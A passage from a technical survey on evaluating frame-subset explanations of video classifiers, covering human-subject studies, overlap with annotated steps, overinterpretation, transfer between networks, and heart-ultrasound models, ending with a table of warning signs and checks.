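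The same random control would be useful for frame subsets. If viewers rate a three-frame subset as reasonable evidence for "pouring", they should also rate three random frames from the clip, because both may look convincing if the clip shows pouring throughout.

### Effects on what people do

People may say that an explanation helps them when it does not. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) measured how explanations affected people's work on a task in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*. They asked 160 online workers yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether somebody cut an orange on a plate. All the workers could watch the videos, and three of the four groups also saw an AI system's answers, which were right for 16 of the 20 questions.

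One group saw no answers from the system, and another saw answers without explanations. A third group saw answers with the system's real explanations: highlighted segments of the video, scores for the detected action, object and location, and the most likely combinations of the three. The last group saw explanations that the system had produced for other questions. The researchers checked that these did not happen to point to anything useful.

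Workers with the real explanations made the fewest errors. Those with the wrong explanations made significantly more errors than workers who saw answers alone, and more than workers who had no AI system. They were faster than the workers without explanations and agreed with the system least often. Nourani and colleagues conclude that these workers lost trust in the system and rejected answers that were correct.

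Highlighted segments, like frame subsets, show a viewer where to look. An unfaithful subset could do similar harm by sending a viewer to the wrong part of a long video. But the wrong explanations in this study were also implausible, because they concerned other questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of unfaithfulness from that of implausibility. It also did not test the more dangerous explanations that look convincing but misdescribe the model. Workers shown these might trust the system too much and make the opposite kind of error.

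The benefit of the real explanations may also have little to do with understanding the system. A highlighted segment helps a worker find the orange in the video, whatever the worker thinks of the AI. In a second task, workers who had seen the system's answers had to predict how it would answer 20 new questions. Those who had seen real explanations did no better than those who had seen wrong ones or none. A similar task would suit frame subsets well, with people studying a classifier's subsets on some clips and then predicting which new clips it will get wrong.

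### Overlap with evidence that people marked

If people mark the evidence before they see an explanation, its appearance can't influence their marks. COIN, the collection of instructional videos, has suitable marks because annotators recorded when each step of a task starts and ends. Trędowicz and colleagues compared these times with the frames that their method, READ, ranked highest. They could use only the 706 test videos still available on YouTube.

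They used three measures. The first is how often the highest-ranked frame falls inside the marked step, and the second is the share of positive attribution that falls inside it. The third is the overlap between the top 25% of frames and the step, calculated as the number of frames they share divided by the number of frames in either. The ranges below cover three sizes of VideoMamba.

| Method | Top frame inside the step | Attribution inside the step | Overlap of the top 25% |
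|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 53–59% | 60–61% | 0.24 |
| MambaLRP | 47–50% | 55–57% | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 46–49% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Layer-CAM | 18–37% | 34–45% | 0.16–0.17 |
| Random | 44–52% | 50% | 0.17–0.18 |
| Middle frames first | 7% | – | 0.11 |

READ does best on every measure, but its lead over chance is modest. Random attribution falls inside the steps half the time, so the steps must fill about half of each clip on average. The results for the top frame are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests they come from 300 clips. If so, each has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and READ's lowest result, 53%, is hard to distinguish from 50%. The share of attribution inside the step varies less across network sizes and is better evidence of a real effect.

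The overlap scores look low partly because their maximum is well below 1. If a step fills 16 of 32 frames and a method selects eight, the score is only 8/16, or 0.50, even when all eight fall inside the step. With five inside, it is 5/19, or 0.26. With four inside, the number expected by chance, it is 4/20, or 0.20.

The middle frame falls inside the step in only 7% of clips, though a random frame does so in about half. The steps must therefore be very unevenly placed, and a method could beat chance by favouring the right positions without responding to what the frames show. Scoring each clip's attributions against the step times from a different clip would test for this, because any remaining lead over chance would come from position alone.

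Selecting a frame outside the marked step is not necessarily a mistake. The annotators recorded when the step happened, but the classifier has to name the whole task. For "open a champagne bottle", a frame of the unopened bottle on a table may be good evidence, even though nobody has begun to open it.

Chance agreement is easy to calculate for a frame subset. If people mark eight of 16 frames and the subset contains three, 56 of the 560 possible subsets lie entirely inside the marked frames, so a random subset would agree perfectly 10% of the time. Perfect agreement on one clip is weak evidence, but it would be strong evidence if it occurred on most of 100 clips.

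Carter and colleagues used human marks in a different way when they studied beer reviews. An annotator had selected the sentences that expressed an opinion about a beer's aroma. The researchers ran their network on those sentences alone and calculated

score on the human-chosen sentences − score on the full review.

A result near zero means the evidence a person would use is also enough for the network, while a strongly negative result means the network needs other evidence. The results varied widely, so the network based many of its decisions on text that the annotator had not considered relevant.

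They then compared this difference with how closely each sufficient subset matched the human selection, and found a correlation of 0.49. The network's sufficient subsets tended to lie inside the human-chosen sentences when those sentences preserved its score, and elsewhere when they did not. One would expect this if the subsets were faithful. Disagreement with the annotator was partly due to the network itself, not simply to errors in the explanation. Selection length could explain some of the correlation, because a longer selection is more likely both to contain the subset and to preserve the score.

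The method is easy to apply to video. Suppose a viewer of the pretending clip marks frames A and B, where the object goes into the bag. The classifier's confidence on those frames is 0.20, so the difference is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. For a viewer who marks B and C, the difference is −0.05, so only the second viewer's frames are enough for the classifier. Unlike an overlap score, this difference does not penalise a viewer for choosing a near-duplicate of a frame in the subset.

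### Which questions people consider temporal

Marking frames shows where people see evidence, but not whether they think it depends on time. Ok and Lee (2026), in *TEMPCORE*, compared a model-based measure of this with human ratings, for models that answer questions about videos. They used an image-text model to find the 32 frames that best matched each question and its correct answer, and the 32 that matched worst. They gave both sets to eight video-language models and calculated

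(number of models right with the best frames − number right with the worst) / 8.

If five models answer correctly with the best frames and two with the worst, the score is 3/8, or 0.375. Ok and Lee call a question "key" if its score is above 0.15, which means at least two more models answer correctly with the best frames than with the worst. They call a question "anti-key" if its score is below −0.15, and the rest "non-key".

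One annotator then rated 100 questions from 1 to 5 for how far the answer required temporal information.

| Type of question | Number | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 32 | 4.66 | 97% |
| Anti-key | 20 | 3.55 | 60% |
| Non-key | 48 | 2.98 | 48% |

The rank correlation between the ratings and the absolute value of the score was 0.39. The annotator usually considered a question temporal if it depended on the choice of frames, but the reverse held much less often, as 23 of the 48 non-key questions also received a 4 or 5. A question may require knowing the order of two events, but any 32 frames spread across a short clip may show both.

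The anti-key questions show a problem with choosing frames by their content. For "Did the yellow object leave the scene?", the image-text model selects frames in which the object is visible, but the models need frames that show it has gone. Anti-key questions had a higher mean rating than non-key ones, but there were so few of them that the difference was not statistically significant.

One annotator cannot establish what people in general consider temporal, and this one could skip questions when the judgement felt unclear, which probably raised the agreement. Ok and Lee's score measures sensitivity to which frames a model receives, and they do not claim that it measures temporal reasoning. A model can be sensitive to a single informative picture. It would likewise be a mistake to treat a necessary frame in a subset as evidence that the classifier uses time.

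### Recognition from two tiny frames

The experiments closest to a sufficient-subset search use people in place of the classifier. In *What Can Human Minimal Videos Tell Us About Dynamic Recognition Models?*, Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021) looked for the smallest clips from which people could still recognise an action.

The researchers started with UCF101 clips of people using objects, such as a mop or a violin. They took two to five frames from each clip and cropped the same 50-by-50-pixel square from each frame. The frames played in a loop at two per second. At each step of the search, the researchers made several smaller versions by trimming a corner, lowering the resolution or removing one frame. Thirty online workers described each version in their own words. A version counted as recognisable if more than half of them named both the object and the action, and the search continued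 from the recognisable versions. It ended at a "minimal video", which people could recognise even though they could not recognise any of its smaller versions. Nobody saw two versions of the same type of action, so earlier versions could not give the answer away.

| Version | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Original clip, 175 frames on average | 94% |
| One step larger than the minimal video | 81% |
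| Minimal video, two frames | 71% |
| Minimal video, cropped or at lower resolution | 29% |
| Minimal video with one frame removed | 16% |

The frames in these 20 minimal videos measured about 20 by 20 pixels. Part of the fall in recognition from 71% to 16% comes from the search, which stops only where recognition crosses 50%. But with 30 viewers, a recognition rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance cannot explain most of the 55-point gap.

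The two frames of a minimal video look very similar, so the second adds little new picture content. Ben-Yosef and colleagues attribute the gain in recognition to motion. Viewers who recognised a minimal video could also label details in it, such as an arm or a stick, but struggled to do so with one frame removed. Motion seems to have helped them make out the objects as well as the action.

These clips come from UCF101, on which classifiers can often do well from a single full-size frame. A person can also recognise mopping from one sharp picture, but needs motion when the picture shrinks to 20 pixels. Whether recognition relies on time therefore depends on the available static evidence as well as on the action. A frame subset found at full resolution shows only what the classifier needs when the pictures are clear.

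The researchers also tested three types of network popular at the time. C3D, trained on ordinary UCF101 clips, was much less accurate on the minimal videos than on the originals. In one typical example, 75% of people named the action, but the right answer was not among the network's top ten. This comparison favours people, because the network had never seen such tiny crops. Its failure may be due more to the unnatural input than to an inability to combine frames.

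To address this, they retrained a version of C3D on 25 positive and 10,000 negative examples to detect one kind of minimal video, a particular view of somebody rowing. It separated new examples well, with an average precision of 0.94, but it scored 30 negative examples higher than most of the real rowing videos, and people mistook none of those 30 for rowing. Removing a frame also reduced the network's scores much less sharply than it reduced human recognition, so the network had learned to detect these videos without depending on the second frame as people did.

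The retrained network had only 25 positive examples of one action, which may have been too few for it to learn the human strategy. The experiment also used old networks and has no results for video transformers such as V-JEPA 2. It is still the best template for comparing people with a classifier, because it measures what people can do with reduced evidence rather than asking them to judge an explanation.

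### Giving people and the classifier the same frames

A direct test of frame subsets would combine the recognition task with the random control. For each clip, the researcher would find a sufficient subset for the classifier and draw a random subset of the same size. People and the classifier would then receive both subsets with the same fill-in, speed and resolution. Carter, Jain and colleagues ran a related test with masked photographs.

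Each viewer should see only one version of a clip. A separate group should see the full 16-frame clip, since viewers who don't know an action can't be expected to learn it from a subset. Something-Something has too many labels (174) to choose from, so viewers need a short list that includes the true class, the predicted class and similar actions. The classifier's answer should then be its highest-scoring class on the same list. With forward fill, some viewers should also see the kept frames side by side, in case the freezes and jumps distract them.

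With 30 viewers per version, the difference between two recognition rates has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. A gap of less than about 25 points on a single clip could easily be due to chance, so the test needs many clips.

A sufficient subset keeps the classifier's own prediction. The classifier will therefore usually be right on the subset if it was right on the full clip, and wrong if it was wrong. The new information comes from the people:

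| | Most people right | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | The frames contain evidence that people can use | The classifier may use a cue that people miss or distrust |
| **Classifier wrong** | The frames contain evidence that the classifier misreads | The frames may leave out what separates the two actions |

When viewers and the classifier both recognise the action from the selected frames, the significance of their agreement depends on how well viewers do with random frames. If 80% of viewers recognise the action from the selected frames and 78% from random ones, almost any frames would be enough, as in the cello clip. If the figures are 80% and 40%, the selected frames are unusually informative for people as well. Even then, viewers and the classifier may use different evidence: viewers may follow the object out of the bag while the classifier responds to the position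 of a hand.

If the classifier is right and people are wrong, the first thing to check is the fill-in. If the classifier's confidence stays high when the fill-in is changed to black frames or neighbouring frames, the classifier may be using the background, or a real but subtle clue such as the texture of a surface. The result does not by itself make the classifier unreliable. It is also useful to test whether the clue still works on clips from a different source.

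The handstand-walking clips that mc3-18 labels as push-ups could produce either of the other two outcomes. If most viewers choose "handstand walking" from one frozen frame, that frame contains a static clue that the classifier misses. If they choose "handstand push-ups", as the classifier does, the mistake is understandable, and the evidence against it must be in the movement or the discarded frames. Recording which wrong answer people give is important, because scattered answers would mean only that the frame is unclear.

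The test can also be reversed, by finding frames that suffice for people and showing them to the classifier. If the classifier fails on these frames, it needs evidence that people do not need. Finding the frames with one backward pass over 16 frames means testing 135 selections, which at 30 viewers each would take 4,050 responses for a single clip. Starting from five frames, as Ben-Yosef and colleagues sometimes did, reduces this to 14 selections and 420 responses.

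To compare temporal reliance, the classifier and some of the viewers should see the selected frames in reverse. In the pretending clip, people who see the object inside the bag and then outside should choose "pretending to put something into something". Those who see the two frames reversed should choose "putting something into something". If the classifier gives "pretending" the same confidence in both directions, it has reached the human answer without using the frame order that people relied on.

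## Cases in which a frame subset misleads

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a frame subset even when the fill-in is harmless and the metric is fair. The usual mistake is to treat a result about the selected frames as a result about the full clip, the filmed event or the classifier's reasons.

### Sufficient but not used

Although the classifier can reach its prediction from a sufficient subset of frames alone, it may have reached that prediction in a different way on the full clip.

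For example, a hypothetical classifier might recognise front crawl in two ways. Its appearance score depends on lane ropes, which are visible only in frame 3 of a four-frame clip. Its movement score depends on how the swimmer's arms change across all four frames, and drops sharply if any frame is missing or out of order. The class confidence is the larger of the two scores.

| Input | Appearance score | Movement score | Class confidence |
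|---|---|---|---|
| Full clip | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Frame 3 alone, repeated | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Full clip without frame 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Full clip with the lane ropes painted over | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Frame 3 alone loses only 7.6% of the confidence, so backward selection returns it as the only sufficient subset. It is also necessary, because removing it from the full clip destroys the prediction. In the full clip, the classifier uses frame 3 for the position of the arms. Painting over the ropes there changes nothing, because the movement score has already set the confidence. The ropes matter only when the movement evidence is missing, as it is when frame 3 is shown alone. A reader who saw only the subset would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier relied on recognising the pool in the full clip.

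The same problem affects collections of subsets. If a model outputs the largest of several scores, the search in Carter and colleagues' 2019 paper returns every group of features whose score passes the threshold, although the largest score alone determined the output. Attributing the decision to the whole collection, as they say one can, can therefore mislead.

V-JEPA 2 misclassified the pretending clip, although one subset of its frames made the model confident in the true class. The clip is therefore a real example of an unused route. Wijayasingha writes that multiple subsets can reveal the reasoning pathways "available to the model", and "available" is accurate because the model may not use those pathways on the full clip.

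One can test whether the classifier used a piece of evidence by keeping every frame and altering only that evidence, as with the lane ropes. If the confidence falls, the evidence mattered on the full clip. If it doesn't, the classifier may not have used the evidence, or it may have relied on another copy elsewhere in the clip. Altering every visible copy at once distinguishes between these explanations.

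### Evidence that means nothing to people

A small part of the input may also give a classifier strong evidence for a class, even when that part contains nothing meaningful to a person. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation in their 2020 work on images.

They used backward selection to keep 5% of the pixels in each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and set the rest to zero. Three convolutional networks classified the remaining pixels almost as accurately as whole images:

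| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people then tried to classify 100 images, ten from each class, that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They saw each image with 5%, then 30%, then 50% of its pixels.

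| Pixels kept | Average human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and people get about 94% on whole images. Colour may explain why the participants did slightly better than chance on the smallest subsets, since a blue patch suggests a ship, a bird or an aeroplane. There were only four participants, but the gap between their 19% and the networks' 93–95% is far too large for that to matter much. Seeing the same images three times could have helped them with the larger subsets, but not with the 5% subsets, which came first.

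To test whether overconfidence could explain the result, Carter and colleagues recalibrated the networks so that their confidence better matched their accuracy, then searched again for subsets with at least 99% confidence. For ResNet18, the average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, still far less than people need.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the 5% subsets alone. These networks were 92.5%, 95.0% and 92.6% accurate on the corresponding subsets of new images. The researchers conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals, which a network can learn and apply to new images.

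Part of this signal probably comes from the search, which runs the original network on each test image and keeps the pixels that support that network's prediction. The choice of pixels can therefore pass the prediction on to the new network. The results across network designs fit this explanation. ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate after training on whole images, but 94.9% accurate when trained and tested on subsets selected with ResNet18, which is almost exactly ResNet18's own accuracy on those subsets. Removing 95% of the pixels should not make a network more accurate unless the selection itself carries information.

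Random pixels avoid this problem and still contain a signal. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels were 50–54% accurate, about five times the accuracy of guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random 10% of the pixels and 71.4% with a selected 10%, so most of the signal there does not depend on the search.

Some of the ImageNet subsets were easier to interpret. In an image of a pizza, the selected pixels followed the plate and the table, and in one of a giant panda they included bamboo. Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The subsets show that the background can be enough for a classification, but the network may still use the pizza when it is visible, just as the swimming classifier used the arms.

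Whole frames preserve far more meaning than scattered pixels, and a viewer can usually recognise the objects and the scene in a single frame. A search over frames also has far fewer chances to find a strange combination, because there are 560 ways to choose three frames from 16 but more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 5% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The accuracies from the image study are therefore weak evidence of how often overinterpretation occurs with frames.

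A frame subset would show the same problem only if the classifier remained accurate on the selected frames, even with a different fill-in, while people did little better than chance on them. The classifier could then be using evidence that viewers overlook in a full picture, such as compression marks or a faint logo. If people can name the action, but only from the scene, the classifier may be taking a static shortcut, but the frame is still meaningful to them.

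An unusually small subset may be a warning sign. In the image study, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them. Lower confidence would normally make a subset larger, because the search reaches a fixed threshold sooner. One could look for the same pattern in Something-Something v2, but it would be hard to see in UCF101, where most subsets already contain a single frame.

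Carter and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, randomly hiding 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. This reduced accuracy on ordinary images by one to three percentage points, but raised it by about five to six points on images with added noise, blur or other damage. The sufficient subsets also grew. The natural equivalent for video would be to drop random frames during training. This would also make the filled clips more like the training clips, so a change in subset size would not necessarily reflect a change in what the network uses as evidence.

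### A fact about the classifier, not the video

It is tempting to call the selected frames "the key moments of the video", but another classifier may need different ones.

The image subsets show how large the difference can be. The 5% subsets selected with one ResNet18 gave these accuracies on networks that had trained on whole images:

| Network that received the subsets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same ResNet18 | 94.8% |
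| ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| VGG16 | 27.5% |
| Another ResNet18 with different starting weights | 25.8% |

Even retraining the same network design can therefore make an old explanation obsolete. New networks of other designs could learn to classify the pixels, but the existing ones had not learned to use them in that form. All three existing networks still did better than the 10% they achieved on random pixels, so they used some of the same evidence as the original network.

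On UCF101, mc3-18's frame subsets transferred to r3d-18 better than r3d-18's did to mc3-18. Wijayasingha suggests that mc3-18, the more accurate network, may find more reliable frames, but adds that differences in design or training could also explain the asymmetry.

The fill-in could be another cause. Backward selection tests many filled clips and keeps those that its own network handles well, but the same freezes and jumps may disrupt a second network. One can check this by giving the second network random subsets of the same size with the same fill-in. If it does equally badly on those, the drop is little evidence about the selected frames.

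Two classifiers may respond to the same event even when a frame subset found for one transfers poorly to the other. For example, one might need frame 6 and the other frame 7, where both frames show the same hand movement. Comparisons should therefore cover what the selected frames show as well as their positions. An explanation should also name the classifier and its version, as in "mc3-18 stays confident on frames 3 and 9".

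### Showing one subset out of several

A single subset looks like the reason for a prediction, even when several other subsets also explain it. To keep the pictures readable, Wijayasingha shows at most three subsets per clip in the main examples, fewer than V-JEPA 2 had on average.

A subset isn't the real reason for a prediction just because a search returns it first. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words that each supported a positive prediction about aroma. If the explanation had shown only the first group, a reader might have expected the prediction to change without those words, even though either of the other groups could have preserved it.

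The search method can affect which subset is found first. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues compared full backward selection with their faster, gradient-based version. The faster search tended to select pixels near the edges of the images, while the full search produced different patterns, though both sets of pixels passed the same threshold. A chart of where selected frames fall within clips could similarly reflect the choice of search, even after ties are handled.

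Near-duplicate frames make the positions even less meaningful. In one example from *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha condensed a clip with frames 0 to 15. Frame 0 could represent frames 0 to 4, and frame 14 could represent frames 8 to 15. If an explanation selected frame 14, a reader might conclude that the end of the action was decisive, although frame 8 might have worked equally well. Checking this would require replacing frame 14 with frame 8 and running the classifier again, because the grouping algorithm only tests whether the chosen keyframe can replace the others.

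For clips of up to 16 frames, one can list every sufficient subset and find the frames they share. A frame that belongs to all of them is necessary, because the full clip without it is not sufficient. In the pretending clip, the only sufficient subsets are the pair B and C and the full clip, so B and C are both necessary. In the cello clip, no frame belongs to every sufficient subset, so an explanation should show D and E together as alternatives.

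When listing every alternative subset is impractical, repeating the search with random tie-breaking gives some idea of how many exist. Grouping subsets that show the same thing is also worthwhile.

### Subsets that raise the confidence

Sometimes the classifier is much more confident when given the subset than when given the clip the subset is supposed to explain, as mc3-18 was on average. The removed frames may have contained evidence against the class, or the fill-in may have made the remaining evidence look stronger.

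Suppose a classifier gives "pouring" a confidence of 0.55 on a full clip and 0.95 on three of its frames. A reader who sees only those frames would think the clip clearly showed pouring, even though the classifier found almost as much evidence for other classes in the full clip. The frames explain how it would classify a cleaner clip, but not why it was uncertain about this one.

The usual definition of sufficiency allows this because it limits only how far confidence may fall. Wijayasingha explicitly accepts negative drops and treats them as a sign that a subset improved the class probability. This makes sense if the aim is to find the strongest evidence for a class. But if the aim is to reproduce the original decision, the definition should limit increases too.

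One option is to allow equal changes in log-odds in both directions, where the log-odds of a confidence p are log[p / (1 − p)]. With a tolerance of 0.1, a confidence of 0.55 may fall to 0.495, which lowers the log-odds from 0.20 to −0.02. An equal increase would raise them to 0.42, a confidence of about 0.60. A subset that gives a confidence of 0.95 would therefore fail, and the search would have to keep some of the frames that made the classifier uncertain.

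Subsets that fail this stricter test are still useful for finding distracting frames. One can add the removed frames back to the subset one at a time and record which ones lower the confidence and which other class gains. In the pouring example, a frame in which the bottle is upright again might raise the confidence in "pretending to pour". Showing that frame beside the original three would explain the classifier's uncertainty much better.

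### Agreement with experts: heart ultrasound

A classifier and a viewer can use the same frame for different reasons, and their agreement can hide this. Medical video is useful for studying the problem because doctors have precise rules about which frames matter.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Anatomically Faithful but Temporally Diffuse*, studied networks that estimate ejection fraction from heart ultrasound. This is the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, expels with each beat. A clinician traces the ventricle in the frame where it is fullest and in the frame where it is emptiest, estimates the two volumes and calculates

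(full volume − empty volume) / full volume.

If the ventricle's volume falls from 120 to 50 millilitres, the ejection fraction is 58%. An explanation that selected exactly the two frames showing these volumes would therefore look correct to a cardiologist.

Han and Kim tested VideoMAE, a transformer, and R(2+1)D, a convolutional network with separate filters for space and time, on 1,276 ultrasound studies. The networks received 32 frames and produced a number instead of a class. The average error was 7.1 percentage points for VideoMAE and 4.8 for R(2+1)D.

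Han and Kim first compared attribution maps with experts' tracings of the ventricle. The 30% of regions that each map ranked highest covered 46% of the ventricle for VideoMAE and 70% for R(2+1)D, compared with 31% for random maps. They therefore call both networks "anatomically faithful". But overlap with an expert's tracing measures plausibility, and their deletion test doesn't support the claim of faithfulness. Removing regions in the order of VideoMAE's map changed the model's estimate by an average of 5.5 points over the test, while removing them at random changed it by 5.6. Han and Kim attribute this result to the unnatural inputs that deletion creates, which is possible, but even then the test would not support their claim.

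A more direct test would hide the ventricle in all 32 frames and compare the change in the estimate with the change from hiding an equal area elsewhere. If the ventricle were hidden in only the two annotated frames, it would still be visible in the other 30, and the estimate might hardly change even if the network relied only on the ventricle.

Han and Kim tested reliance on time by replacing each pair of neighbouring frames with the clip's average picture and measuring the effect. Replacing frames near the two annotated moments, when the ventricle is fullest and emptiest, had only 1.05 times the effect expected by chance for VideoMAE and 1.15 times for R(2+1)D. They point out that the ventricle's shape is visible in every frame, so a network can estimate ejection fraction without giving much extra weight to those moments.

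Repeated heartbeats could also have reduced these figures. The 32 frames span 62 frames of the original video, and Han and Kim put one heartbeat at about 20 to 30 frames. At that rate, each clip contains at least two beats, so hiding the annotated moments leaves others when the ventricle is equally full or empty. At 60 beats a minute, one beat would take 50 frames and there would be less repetition. The network might compare full and empty ventricles and still respond little when one pair is hidden. Hiding every full and empty moment together would better test whether it makes that comparison.

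The results for children show that agreement with experts does not establish that a prediction is reliable. Without further training, R(2+1)D's maps covered the ventricle 1.86 times as well as random maps on 1,182 children's studies, compared with 2.25 times for adults, so a doctor looking only at the maps would have seen little sign that the estimates were poor. But the correlation between the model's estimates and the experts' values fell from 0.85 for adults to 0.57 for children. Its average error for children was 7.2 percentage points, worse than the 6.0 it would have had by predicting the group's average for every child.

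A frame subset could also mislead when a network gives nearly the same output for every video. Two versions of VideoMAE, trained on a tenth of the data, each gave almost the same estimate for every patient. Their errors averaged about 8.6 points, but their estimates had almost no correlation with the experts' values. For such a network, nearly any frames would preserve the output, including the two that a cardiologist would choose. Testing random pairs of frames would show that the cardiologist's pair isn't special, because most random pairs would preserve the output too.

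If a network's estimate does depend on the patient, one can replace the fullest and emptiest frames with two from the middle of the beat. If the estimate stays the same, the network did not need to compare the two extremes. If it changes in the direction expected from the new volumes, there is stronger evidence that the network makes a clinically meaningful comparison.

### Signs and checks

| Case | Sign | Check |
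|---|---|---|
| The subset is sufficient, but the classifier did not use that evidence | Confidence on the full clip barely changes when the evidence disappears | Alter every copy of the evidence while keeping all the frames in place |
| The evidence means nothing to people | The classifier is accurate on the frames, but viewers are near chance | Test people on the same frames, then repeat the classifier's test with another fill-in |
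| A reader treats the subset as a fact about the video | Another classifier fails on the same frames | Search separately with each classifier, and test random subsets for damage from the fill-in |
| The explanation shows one subset out of several | Different searches return different frames | List all the sufficient subsets of a short clip and group those that show the same evidence |
| The subset raises confidence | Confidence is well above its full-clip value | Report both values and restore the removed frames one at a time |
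| Agreement with people hides a different reason | Experts approve of the frames, but random frames preserve the output equally well | Change the feature that experts use and see whether the output changes as expected |
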